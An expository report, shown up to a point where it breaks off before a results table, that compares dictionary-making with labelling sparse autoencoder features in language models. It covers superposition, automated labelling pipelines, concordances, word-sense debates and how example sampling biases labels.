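# What dictionary-making teaches about labelling learned features from text examples

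## Features, labels and concordances

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into long lists of numbers to predict what comes next. Interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers represent. One common method is to pick out a single pattern in the numbers, collect passages where the pattern is strong, and have a second language model write a short description of what the passages have in common. The pattern is a *feature* and the description is its *label*. A label might be "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in computer code".

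Dictionary-makers, or lexicographers, have done something similar with words for much longer. They gather many examples of a word in use, decide how many meanings the examples show, and write a definition for each. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether their experience carries over to features, so how far to trust the analogy depends on how alike the two tasks are.

### Why single neurons are hard to label

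The obvious thing to label is a neuron, which in a language model is one position in a list of numbers that a layer computes for each token. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of labelling methods, counts a neuron as firing when its value is above zero. Many neurons stand for more than one thing, which makes labelling them difficult as well as slow. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*. Linguists normally use the similar term *polysemy* for related meanings, such as the mouth of a person and the mouth of a river, whereas citations and Korean text are not related in this way.

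The leading explanation is *superposition*. A list of n numbers is a point in a space with n dimensions, and a network can represent a property of the text as a direction in that space. Only n directions can be at exact right angles to one another, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent many more properties than it has neurons. This causes some interference, because when one property is present, directions that overlap with it look slightly active too. The interference is a small problem when each property is sparse, meaning absent from nearly all text, because two overlapping properties then rarely occur together.

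*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two properties in one dimension. Suppose the property "written in French" adds 1 to a single number and "mentions a dog" subtracts 1. A later step can take a positive value as French and a negative value as a dog, and it goes wrong only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each property occurs independently in one text in a hundred, both occur together in one text in ten thousand. A person who looked only at this number would see it change for French and for dogs, and would look for a connection between them without finding one.

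Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in tiny networks trained on artificial data, and said it was unclear how much of this would generalise to real networks. Neurons can also become mixed without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with one on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss (the penalty that training reduces) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Because this loss is lower, training favours the mixed neuron.

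### Sparse autoencoders

If the meaningful units are directions that cut across neurons, someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the first half, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

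$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's internal state at one token, a list of $D$ numbers. The weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ are another list of $D$ numbers, specific to feature $i$, and $b_i$ is a single number that shifts the point at which the feature starts to fire. ReLU leaves positive values alone and turns negative values into zero. The result $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's *activation*, and most of the time it is exactly zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the state from the activations:

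$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

$F$ is the number of features, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, $\mathbf{c}$ is a fixed offset, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the SAE's approximation of $\mathbf{x}$. Training adjusts all the weights, directions and offsets to make this quantity small on average:

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

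The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activation, which pushes the SAE towards using few features at a time. The researcher sets the balance between the two by choosing $\lambda$.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, so nearly all the terms in the decoder equation's sum were zero. The active features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's state.

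Training produces each feature as a direction and a serial number, without any reference to meaning. Someone then has to work out what the feature is about.

The technical literature calls this kind of method "dictionary learning" and the set of directions a "dictionary". The term comes from mathematics, where it refers to the problem of writing data as sparse sums of elements from a learned collection, and it has nothing to do with dictionaries of words. Labelling the features, which comes afterwards, is the part that resembles lexicography. To avoid confusion, this report from here on calls all the features of one SAE together a *feature set*.

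### How a feature gets its label

The standard labelling procedure predates its use on SAEs. It began in May 2023 with OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to the neurons of GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) gives the settings. The researchers ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token. For each neuron, they showed the much larger GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activation, along with the activation values, and asked for a short description. GPT-4 then had to predict the neuron's activations on text from the description alone, and the researchers scored the description by how closely the predictions matched the actual activations.

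OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and OpenAI said the vast majority scored poorly. One reason it suggested was that a neuron with many unrelated triggers has no short description.

That made SAE features an attractive next target. Working in parallel, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues both applied the labelling procedure for neurons to features. In the Bricken study, one author also graded a sample by hand without knowing which items were neurons and which were features. On a rubric where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the grader could not even form a guess. The sample was small and the grader had a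 stake in the result, but it is hard to attribute so large a gap to either.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, turned the procedure into an open-source pipeline. They run 10 million tokens of web text through a model and its SAE, store every activation, cut out 32-token passages in which a given feature fires, and mark the tokens where it fires. An open-weight language model, acting as the labeller, takes the marked passages and writes a label of about a sentence. Another call to a language model scores the label by testing how well it separates passages where the feature fires from those where it does not.

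Rare features are hard to label, much as rare words are hard for a lexicographer to define. In one large feature set, with 131,000 features per layer, 15% of the features never fired in those 10 million tokens, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the share that never fired fell to 1%. A feature that looks dead may therefore fire on a different kind of text.

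Researchers use machines to label features because there are too many to label by hand. The feature sets that Google has released for two of its Gemma models would need tens of millions of labels. At a minute each, ten million would take one person about eighty years of full-time work. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about \$1,300 with an open model, against roughly \$200,000 with earlier methods. So in practice, no one has ever looked at most of these features, and people will read only their labels.

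### Concordance lines and marked passages

Lexicographers have their own standard format for looking at many examples at once, the *concordance*, which lists the occurrences of a word in a body of text, each with the words around it. Friars compiled one for the Latin Bible in the thirteenth century, and in 1946 the Jesuit Roberto Busa began to make one for Thomas Aquinas with IBM's help. The modern layout puts the word in the middle of each line, with a little text on either side. *Searching and Concordancing* (Wynne, 2008) distinguishes reading across a line, to learn what the word means in that one place, from reading down the page, to see which patterns repeat. The full list for a common word is too long, so Wynne suggests about 40 lines for a first look, chosen at random or at regular intervals so that they do not all come from one text.

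The table below sets six invented concordance lines for the word *strain* beside six invented passages for a feature. The marks « » show where the feature fires, and the last column gives its activation there. The lines and passages are not matched row by row.

| Text before | Word | Text after | Passage for the feature | Activation |
|---:|:---:|:---|:---|---:|
| the cable parted under the | **strain** | and the barge swung round | by Tuesday the milk had «curdled» in its jug | 9.1 |
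| a drought-resistant | **strain** | of wheat from the highlands | bread in that tin goes «mouldy» within days | 8.7 |
| three months apart put a | **strain** | on the marriage | a smell of «rotten» eggs near the boiler | 7.9 |
| the clinic identified the | **strain** | from a throat swab | the fish was «off» and half the table fell ill | 6.2 |
| leave it to cool, then | **strain** | through a fine sieve | talks had «soured» long before the vote | 2.4 |
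| those at the back had to | **strain** | to hear the announcement | the page was loading «stale» data from the cache | 1.8 |

Both readers have the same job. A reader of the left side soon sees that the wheat and throat swab examples belong together, that the sieve example is on its own, and that the cable and marriage examples might count as one meaning or two. On the right, "food that has spoiled" covers the first four passages. For the last two, the reader must widen the label to "things that have gone bad", treat them as a second pattern, or dismiss them as noise. *I don't believe in word senses* (Kilgarriff, 2008) describes a word's meanings as nothing more than clusters of such examples, sorted to suit somebody's purpose. On that view, the two tasks look very similar.

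### Where the likeness fails

The two columns are less alike than they look. The lines on the left all come from people who meant something by *strain* and expected others to understand it. The lexicographer belongs to the same community, can check a definition against intuition, and can count on other speakers to object if it is wrong. A feature has no speakers who meant something when it fired on "soured", so its labeller can check a label only against the record of activations. There may not even be a suitable word for the feature. Elhage and colleagues declined to define features as properties that people can understand, because a network such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might pick up a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described.

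Activation also comes in degrees, whereas a word in a concordance is either in the sentence or not. What a feature responds to can change with the strength of its activation. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature that fires on Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of their training text. Of all the tokens on which the feature was active, 81% were Arabic, but the share was 25% when it was barely active and 98% when it was highly active. The label "Arabic script" therefore fits the strong activations very well and the weak ones poorly.

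A feature is also part of a computation, and its value affects what the model writes next. When the same researchers held the Arabic feature at its maximum while the model was continuing a list of numbers, the effect was visible in the output. A dictionary definition does not have to predict the next word in a sentence, but a feature label that leaves out the effect on the output may miss the feature's main function. Passages show only what activates a feature. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might help the model prepare for a capital letter or count sentences. The passages would look identical in either case. Sometimes passages do not help at all. EleutherAI found a feature that fired on an apparently random mix of function words and punctuation, and its labeller saw no pattern until it was also shown the tokens that the feature made more likely, which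 were "her", "she" and "herself".

The last and deepest difference is that *strain* was an English word before any lexicographer studied it, while a learned feature is a product of the SAE, and different training choices yield different features. One of those choices is the number of features to learn, which Shi and colleagues stress is separate from the unknown number that the model itself uses. They cite Google's own caution that 30 million learned features would not show that a model has 30 million real ones. They also report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, which is a reason to be wary of good scores.

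But at least some learned features reflect something that training puts into a model. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random start, fitted a new SAE to it, and found an Arabic-script feature whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the matching feature in the first model. Arabic script is probably among the easiest features to find twice, because it has its own alphabet. When the researchers shuffled the original model's weights and fitted an SAE to the result, they found many features for single tokens and little else that they could interpret. They stayed agnostic about whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

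## How lexicographers draw senses from examples

Lexicographers who define a word from examples can't look up its true meaning to check their definition, because the dictionary is where people look up meanings. People who label learned features are in much the same position, so it is useful to know how lexicographers work and where they think the process goes wrong.

### From citations to a definition

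Kilgarriff, in *Word Senses* (2006), breaks the work into four steps. The lexicographer:

1. gathers citations, which are recorded occurrences of the word in context;
2. sorts them into clusters, so that each citation has more in common with its own cluster than with any other;
3. works out what holds each cluster together;
4. writes the result as a definition, in the compressed language of dictionaries.

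This description is idealised, since a commercial publisher may allow only twenty minutes for an entry. Oddly, lexicographers sort the examples before they state their reasons. Kilgarriff thinks they are probably not aware of the criteria they sort by, and he calls the third step a "fallible post hoc attempt" to state them. A definition can therefore be wrong even when the cluster of examples it describes is sound.

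One of his examples is *generous*, with separate meanings for money, people and portions. Ten invented citations will do for the first step.

| No. | Citation |
|---:|:---|
| 1 | She left a **generous** donation to the lifeboat fund. |
| 2 | The redundancy terms were **generous**. |
| 3 | My aunt was **generous** to everyone except her sons. |
| 4 | It was **generous** of them to share the credit. |
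| 5 | He ladled out **generous** helpings of stew. |
| 6 | Rub in a **generous** pinch of salt. |
| 7 | The coat has a **generous** hood. |
| 8 | She has always been **generous** with her time. |
| 9 | Two out of ten was **generous**, given the spelling. |
| 10 | On a **generous** estimate, forty people came. |

Citations 1 and 2 form a group about money, 3 and 4 one about people, and 5 and 6 one about portions. Most readers would put the hood in 7 with the portions, which would make that group about size rather than food. Citation 8 describes a person by how much she gives, so it could go with the people or with the money. The last two don't clearly fit any group.

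In the third step, defining "generous" as "larger than usual" would cover both money and portions, merging two clusters into one, but it fails for fines and marks. A larger than usual fine is not generous, and a mark of two out of ten can be generous without being large. "More than the giver had to give" handles both cases but not the hood, which has no giver. A lexicographer short of time might settle for two senses, "(of a person) ready to give more than necessary" and "(of an amount) larger than usual or necessary", even though the second wrongly covers the fine.

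None of the ten citations shows that the fine is a problem, but the lexicographer recognises it from knowing English. Someone labelling a feature would have to find passages about large amounts on which the feature does not fire.

The standard procedure for labelling features either skips the second step, sorting the passages into groups, or leaves no record of it. The labeller reads the passages and records only one description. A later reader therefore cannot tell whether the labeller grouped the passages badly or described a good grouping badly.

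Even with plenty of evidence, lexicographers who work independently can describe the same word quite differently. Stubbs (2007), in *Inferring Meaning*, compared four dictionaries for learners of English, all published in 1995 and based on corpora (large collections of text) of at least 100 million words. The Cobuild dictionary defined a *crony* as a friend with whom someone spends a lot of time, while the Cambridge one defined it as a close friend or colleague of somebody in authority who is usually dishonest. A learner who relied on the Cobuild definition might insult people by accident. Stubbs calls such definitions "little theories of meaning" and doubts that anyone tests them systematically.

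He suggests that one cause may be how much of the surrounding text the lexicographer reads. A "horde of children" sounds harmless by itself, but in the novel it comes from, the phrase is immediately followed by piled-up garbage and filth. Most of the other hordes he looked up were unpleasant too. Labellers that see only short passages could easily miss these unpleasant associations.

### Testing whether a word has two meanings

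Some of the trouble with *generous* comes from not knowing whether two uses count as different meanings. Linguists distinguish three possibilities. In *homonymy*, unrelated words share a spelling, as with *pike* the fish and *pike* the weapon, and knowing one doesn't help in understanding the other. In *polysemy*, the meanings are related, so someone who knows one can partly guess the other. In *vagueness*, a single meaning leaves something unspecified. *Hand* covers left and right hands without having a separate meaning for each. By these definitions, the neuron that fires on both Korean text and academic citations is closest to a homonym.

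Linguists have devised tests to tell ambiguity from vagueness. Kilgarriff describes one of the better ones, the crossed-readings test, in "I Don't Believe in Word Senses" (1997). The sentence "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes" can mean that both women brought fish or that both brought weapons, but not that Mary brought a fish and Agnes a weapon. Because this crossed reading is impossible, *pike* is ambiguous. "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick" can mean that Tom raised his left hand and Dick his right, so *hand* is only vague.

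Those cases are easy to decide without a test. Kilgarriff found harder ones by comparing learners' dictionaries and picking out words that one team of lexicographers had split into separate senses and another had not. One was *bean*, which can mean the plant or the food. People are not sure whether "Ellen bought some beans and so did Harry" can mean that she bought seedlings and he bought a bag from the supermarket, though the test was supposed to settle such doubts.

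Often no fair test sentence exists. *Eat* takes an object in "John ate the apple" and none in "John ate", and any sentence that crosses the two uses is ungrammatical whatever *eat* means. An investigator with enough ingenuity can sometimes find a context that makes a crossed reading acceptable, so the result depends partly on how hard the investigator tries.

Even a clear result from the test can be hard to interpret. "The newspaper costs 25p and sacked all its staff" is an odd sentence. This may be because *newspaper* has one meaning for the copy and another for the company, or because the reader understood the word but found the combination awkward. The test relies on judgements about whole sentences, which cannot separate the two explanations. Kilgarriff adds that people disagree in these judgements, and that one person may accept a crossed reading in one sentence and reject it in the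 next.

Psychologists have tried to answer the question without asking people for judgements. A person who has just heard *doctor* is quicker to recognise *nurse* as a word. After an ambiguous word such as *bank*, people are briefly quicker to recognise words related to either rivers or money, and then only those that fit the context. Kilgarriff reports a 1992 experiment by Williams on adjectives such as *firm*, which can mean solid or strict. When the context called for "strict", people were still quicker to recognise *solid*, but the reverse did not happen. The two meanings were evidently neither fully separate nor equal. The results also varied a great deal between people and between words, so the method can't be used to decide how many senses each of thousands of words has.

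The crossed-readings test doesn't work for features, because they have no speakers to ask, but the choice of examples used to demonstrate such tests matters for features too. A method for deciding whether a feature has one meaning or several will look good if its inventors demonstrate it on the equivalent of a clear case like *pike*, so they need to try it on the equivalent of harder cases like *bean*.

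### Which uses earn an entry

Linguists have not settled what counts as a separate sense, so lexicographers use a practical rule. As Kilgarriff states it, a use deserves its own entry if it is sufficiently frequent and insufficiently predictable. A use is predictable if someone meeting it for the first time would understand it from what they already know.

*Turkey* and *warthog* can both refer to meat, and a reader could work out either sense because English speakers often use an animal's name for its flesh. Dictionaries still list the meat sense of *turkey*, because people talk about eating turkey so often, but leave it out for *warthog*. The colour sense of *tangerine* is harder to predict, so it can be less common and still be included. Homonyms are not predictable at all, so they need only be about as common as any other rare word in the dictionary.

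Kilgarriff tried the rule on *handbag*, which occurs 715 times in the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection of British English. About 97% of these are the ordinary bag. A couple of dozen others stretch the definition or fall outside it. In some, the handbag is a weapon, often Margaret Thatcher's. A football manager describes a scuffle between players as "handbags at 10 paces". A reader could not have predicted this use from the dictionary definition alone, since *briefcases at ten paces* would not have the same effect. *Handbag* was also the name of a style of dance music around 1990. These uses are unpredictable but too rare for the general dictionaries, which left them out. Kilgarriff notes that a dictionary of music journalism from those years would have included the dance music sense.

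Both halves of the rule make sense for features. A reader who sees the earlier label "food that has spoiled" can guess that the feature fires on curdled milk and rotten eggs, so the label doesn't need to mention them. The reader wouldn't guess that the feature also fires on stale data in a cache. Whether the label should mention stale data depends on how often the feature fires on it.

Dictionaries leave out rare uses partly because the price of paper limits their length, and a reader who misses one loses little. A labeller who drops rare uses out of habit is following a rule made for dictionaries, and it can fail for feature labels. Someone checking a model for dangerous behaviour might be interested only in a use that accounts for 1% of a feature's activity.

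### Meaning potential and patterns of use

All this still treats a word as having a list of meanings, long or short. Patrick Hanks, who had written and edited dictionary definitions for more than thirty years, came to think this was a mistake. Hanks (2000) answers the question in his title, *Do Word Meanings Exist?*, with "Yes, but". In his view, a word by itself has only a *meaning potential*, a set of components that different contexts activate.

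A river bank is typically a long, raised, sloping piece of land beside water, but none of these features is required for something to be called a bank. A bank can be made of snow, a pond's bank need not be long, and a grassy bank may run beside a road. In "Adam sat on the bank among the bulrushes", whether the bank slopes doesn't matter unless the text goes on to say that Adam slips down it into the water.

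A single use of a word can also combine components that a dictionary would list as separate senses. *Check*, for example, can mean to inspect something or to hold it back. Hanks found a sentence about European institutions that had "very little checking power", meaning that they could neither inspect much nor stop much. He also looked at 1,000 random occurrences of the noun *bank* and found none in which the river and financial senses were equally plausible. A more common difficulty is with uses such as *blood bank*, which only partly fit one of the listed meanings.

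If context contributes so much to meaning, a lexicographer can easily attribute to a word something that its context supplied. Hanks, in *Mapping Meaning onto Use*, recalls a draft definition of *throw* as "to behave in a wild and uncontrolled manner". When an editor asked for the evidence, the lexicographer produced *throw a fit* and *throw a wobbly*, and the definition was never printed. A labeller that sees a feature fire on the word *threw* in five passages about tantrums could make the same mistake and call it a tantrum feature.

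Hanks recommends grouping the examples by context first, because anyone can observe the context, and only then deciding which contexts express the same meaning. He turned this into a procedure called Corpus Pattern Analysis, and used it mostly on verbs. Kilgarriff and Rychlý, in *Semi-Automatic Dictionary Drafting*, describe how it goes. The lexicographer:

- takes a sample of lines from a corpus, at first usually 200;
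- throws out errors, such as misspellings of other words and nouns that the software has mistaken for verbs;
- identifies the patterns in the remaining lines and assigns each line to one of them;
- writes down for each pattern what follows if someone uses the verb that way.

A pattern consists of the grammar around the verb and the kinds of words that go with it. For *shuffle*, 114 lines remained after the second step, and they yielded six patterns.

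| Pattern | What follows | Share of lines |
|:---|:---|---:|
| A person shuffles somewhere | The person walks slowly without lifting their feet | 54% |
| A person shuffles cards or papers | The person quickly changes their order | 28% |
| A leader shuffles ministers or executives | The leader gives them new posts or fires some of them | 4% |
| A person shuffles off a responsibility | The person refuses it or passes it to someone else | 4% |
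| A person shuffles off their mortal coil | The person dies | 4% |
| A person shuffles through a document | The person reads it quickly and superficially | 3% |

The entry shows how much each pattern matters, which an ordinary numbered list of senses does not. This is valuable because native speakers are unreliable judges of which meaning of a word is the most common, as Hanks reports in *Corpus Evidence and Electronic Lexicography* (2012). When asked for an example, they also tend to give a borderline case instead of a normal one. Most uses of *spoil* in the British National Corpus are about ruining an event or pampering a child, and only about 3% are about food going off. Yet a large research database of word meanings, whose makers started from introspection, covered only the food sense.

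According to *Corpus Pattern Analysis* (2004), finding the patterns takes a great deal of skill, and attaching a meaning to each is a secondary step. The project's annotation manual later set the standard sample at 250 lines and doubled it for verbs with more than 25 patterns. Kilgarriff and Rychlý tried to speed up the work with software that let the lexicographer assign all instances of a word combination to a sense at once. For example, every case of police charging someone would go under the criminal sense of *charge*. Kilgarriff was enthusiastic at first, but when he opened the individual lines, he kept finding some that did not belong. He concluded that doing the job well meant going back to checking line by line.

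There was also no way to measure how many matching lines a pattern would find in new text, or how many of its finds would be wrong, because software of the time could not reliably recognise categories such as "document" or "leader". Feature labels are routinely tested in this way.

### Norms and exploitations

Some lines fit no pattern, however carefully the lexicographer sorts them. Hanks explains this by distinguishing two ways people use words. A *norm* is a conventional use that speakers share. An *exploitation* is a deliberate departure from a norm, which works because the audience knows the norm. In one of his examples, a newspaper reports that central bankers threw another brick at the economy by agreeing on a new measure. The brick is figurative, and readers understand it because they know that people throw bricks to do damage.

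The lexicographer's job is to describe the norms. Hanks warns that a definition loses its focus if it is stretched to cover every exploitation. *Throw* could be defined as "to cause something to affect something else", which would cover the brick, but the reader would learn almost nothing from it. Listing every oddity as a separate sense is no better, and Hanks complains that a best-selling American dictionary lists *newspaper* as a verb. *How people use words* (2012) argues that the norms are manageable, since each word is habitually used in rather few patterns and most of these are unambiguous.

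An exploitation can catch on and become a norm, as the handbag-as-weapon perhaps did. Kilgarriff investigated how this happens by studying uses that did not fit the dictionary senses. Several professional lexicographers had matched each citation to dictionary senses. For a sample of seven words, including *onion*, *rabbit* and *sack*, he examined every citation on which they had disagreed. The full set had about 200 citations per word.

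One misfit described alpine apartment blocks as stacked rabbit hutches. Another described a man called "Santa Claus Ridley" pulling a doubtful gift from his sack. Hardly any of the misfits were completely new. People had called cramped flats rabbit hutches before, and the writer was building on that. A familiar combination of words, such as *rabbit hutch*, usually set off the unusual reading. Kilgarriff concluded that exploitations often start from earlier exploitations and not directly from the norm. He also found no clear line between knowing the word and knowing about the world. For example, the small size of hutches could be part of the definition of *hutch* or a fact about pets.

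### Whether word senses exist

Kilgarriff accepts that when uses shade into one another like this, the numbered senses in a dictionary look like an invention of its editors. He argues that if senses are only clusters of uses that someone sorts for a purpose, then there are no senses without a purpose that determines which differences matter. Lexicographers decide every day whether to lump two uses together or split them, and often the opposite decision would have been just as good. They produce neat lists because publishers want them and buyers use dictionaries to settle arguments. The title of his essay comes from the lexicographer Sue Atkins, who told a workshop in 1994 that she did not believe in word senses.

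Kilgarriff treats *pike*, an apparent counterexample, as a limiting case. Almost anyone who cares what a sentence about a pike means will need to know whether it is the fish or the weapon, so nearly every purpose leads to the same division. How to divide *generous* or *bean* into senses depends on the purpose.

Yorick Wilks, a computer scientist who had worked on the problem since the 1960s or early 1970s, published the reply. In *Senses and Texts* (1998), he calls Kilgarriff's negative claims "simply wrong". His main target was an earlier paper (1993), in which Kilgarriff had compared a sample of text with the *Longman Dictionary of Contemporary English*. Of the words with more than one sense, 87% had at least one occurrence that did not fit exactly one of the dictionary's senses. Many readers took this to mean that dictionary senses do not fit real text.

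Wilks noticed that the figure counts words, not occurrences. Suppose a text contains 100 such words, each of which occurs 100 times, and 87 of them each have one occurrence that doesn't fit. Then 87% of the words have a misfit, but 9,913 of the 10,000 occurrences, or more than 99%, fit. Kilgarriff had not published the numbers needed to tell how far the real text was from this extreme.

Wilks was right about the statistics, but his other evidence supported his case less well. He cited an informal estimate that about 20% of word occurrences could not be matched to a single dictionary sense, and a program that matched 75% to 80% of occurrences correctly. These figures suggest that sorting by dictionary sense is practicable for most text, but 20% is a large share to leave unmatched.

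To show that earlier researchers had not been naive, Wilks quotes a passage he wrote in 1972 about the word *stake*. Someone can have a stake in a country and a stake on a horse race. These are the same sense in a dictionary with one broad sense for investments of any kind, but different senses in a dictionary that treats bets separately. He concluded that telling senses apart is always relative to the dictionary in use. Kilgarriff's view is nearly the same, but he also asks what the dictionary was for.

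Kilgarriff and Wilks disagree mainly about what to do next. Kilgarriff wanted to build senses from clusters of citations. Wilks thought this was worth trying but saw three problems. The clusters have no names, and their breadth depends on the settings of the program that makes them. Some cluster will also always be the closest match to a new occurrence of a word, so the method always finds a sense, which makes its success hard to interpret.

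These objections apply well to learned features. They also come without names, and researchers choose in advance how many there will be. The closest-match problem arises whenever a labeller must put every passage under one of a few descriptions, whether a person or a program made the groups. Allowing "none of these" as an answer solves this problem.

### What a labeller can take from this

In the software that Kilgarriff and Rychlý describe for Corpus Pattern Analysis, a lexicographer can mark a line *u* if it is an error or impossible to assign, and *x* if it is an exploitation. These lines stay on file without distorting the definitions. Feature labels usually come with no record of the passages that didn't fit. A label such as "food that has spoiled" would be much more informative with a note that, say, four passages in fifty did not fit and three of those were about computers.

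The distinction between *u* and *x* does not carry over as well to feature labelling. A lexicographer who calls a line an exploitation is claiming that the writer knew the norm and departed from it on purpose. A feature that fires on stale data has no norm to depart from. Until someone finds out why it fires there, the labeller should record those passages without explaining them away.

A definition or a feature label can be checked later only if the passages behind it are kept. On Kilgarriff's view, a dictionary's citations matter more than its definitions. Someone who has only a feature's label can do little more than trust it. If they also have the passages, the place where the feature fired in each one, and the groups the labeller put them in, they can check the label or sort the passages again.

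A second person may well want to sort the examples differently, because the label was written for some use, stated or not. Someone predicting when the feature will fire would do best with a broad description that includes the stale data, while someone investigating why a model gave bad advice about leftovers would prefer the narrow one about food. Both labels could be accurate, but a reader who doesn't know which use a label was written for may apply it to the other. Dictionary publishers address this by stating on the cover whether the book is for schoolchildren, foreign learners or scholars.

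## Which examples the labeller reads

A labeller can only describe the passages it sees. If a feature responds to both spoiled food and stale data in a cache, but the labeller sees only passages about curdled milk and rotten eggs, the label will be about food, however carefully the labeller sorts them. Lexicographers had this problem for more than a century because they depended on examples that people happened to notice.

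### Fifty slips for *abusion*

The volunteers who gathered evidence for the *Oxford English Dictionary* read books and copied quotations onto slips. Their 1859 instructions were to compare each book with certain standard texts and record only words that those texts lacked. According to *Issues and problems (OED1)*, a history of the dictionary's methods, when James Murray became editor in 1879 he found about 50 slips for the rare word *abusion* and fewer than five for *abuse*. He and his assistants were losing "precious hours" looking for examples of common words, which readers had skipped because they were already in the Bible or Burke.

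Murray's rewritten instructions still asked for a quotation for every word that struck the reader as rare or peculiar, but also for as many as possible for ordinary words. *Directions to readers 1879* notes that he was still often short of quotations for ordinary words and had to make some up, which he marked "Mod." for "modern". According to the language magazine Verbatim, Murray invented examples for each of the first four subsenses of *cake*.

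The instructions were only part of the problem, because readers also tend to overlook familiar words. The dictionary's earliest example of *mirror* as a verb came from an 1820 poem by Keats. In 2002 its editors found earlier uses by Nashe, from 1592, and Hoccleve, from around 1410. The first edition's lexicographers had quoted both works elsewhere, so someone had read them and missed the verb.

Memory may have the same bias, which would explain why people asked for an example of a word's use tend to give an odd one. In *registering conceptual and phraseological prototypes*, a message to a mailing list for corpus linguists, Hanks proposes that people register what is new or unusual and store everyday usage where they cannot easily recall it. He admits that his evidence, a lifetime of watching lexicographers invent examples, is anecdotal.

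Collecting oddities is sometimes useful. Publishers include rare words because people who consult a dictionary of their own language are more likely to look up *abusion* than *abuse*. But a learner or translator who wants to use a word naturally needs to know how people typically use it, as Hanks argues in *Typicality and meaning potentials*, and slips about oddities don't show that.

### Sampling from a corpus

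Lexicographers relied on individually collected citations and their own intuition until the mid-1980s, when they began to use large corpora. A corpus search finds every occurrence of a word, including the ordinary ones. Hanks reports in *The Impact of Corpora on Dictionaries* that only two or three of the 110 uses of *lamely* in the British National Corpus concern a leg. Earlier lexicographers had mostly assumed that such an adverb has all the meanings of its adjective, and so that *lamely* would apply to injured legs as well as to feeble excuses. Some older dictionaries also left out the phrase *hazard a guess*, even though *guess* is the object of *hazard* in over 40% of British uses and nearly 80% of American ones.

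The new difficulty was that corpora contained too many examples to read. Kilgarriff and Kosem (2012), in *Corpus tools for lexicographers*, report that Cobuild's lexicographers produced most of their first dictionary from 8 million words. Several leading dictionaries of the 1990s used 100 million, and later projects used about a billion. The verb *abandon* occurs 4,063 times in the 100-million-word British National Corpus. At the same rate, it would occur about 325 times in Cobuild's 8 million words and 40,000 times in a billion. A lexicographer with twenty minutes for the entry would have less than four seconds for each of the 325 lines and could not read all 40,000.

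Lexicographers' software draws lines at random from the whole corpus, as Wynne advised. Kilgarriff and Kosem imagine a lexicographer who instead reads the lines for *language* from the top of the list, where a few texts about language development happen to appear. Language development would then look far more important than it is.

Someone who reads random lines can still be misled if they ignore the awkward ones. In *Corpus Pattern Analysis*, Hanks therefore requires lexicographers to classify every line in the sample of 200 to 1,000, even if only as "unassignable". This rule prevents the kind of skipping that left Murray without examples of *abuse*.

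Kilgarriff and Kosem describe another tool, the negative filter. Once a lexicographer studying *authority* has dealt with *local authority*, the software can hide every line that contains that phrase, which makes rarer uses of the word easier to see.

A random sample is also only as representative as the corpus. *Bond* usually means a debt in financial texts, a link between atoms in chemistry and a relationship in psychology. Similarly, a feature may fire in one corpus and never in another, as the earlier figures on apparently dead features showed.

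Collier (1994), in *A System for Automating Concordance Line Selection*, suggested having a program choose the most central lines, meaning those that best represent the rest. This differs from showing a labeller the passages where a feature is most active, because those passages are extreme on one measurement and may have little in common with the others.

### Labels from the strongest passages

The first automatic labelling of neurons used *peak examples*, the passages with the highest activation. An alternative is *typical examples*, drawn at random from all the passages on which a feature fires. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues compared these two methods and a third, which ranks the passages by activation and draws from every level of the ranking.

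They wrote labels for more than 500 features in each of these ways. They then tested each label on 100 passages where the feature fired, ten from each tenth of the ranking, and 100 where it did not. In the detection test, a language model reads the label and picks the passages where the feature should fire. In the fuzzing test, it judges whether the marks in a passage are on the right tokens. The embedding test turns the label and the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how similar the lists are. The table gives median scores. Guessing would score about 0.5 on each test.

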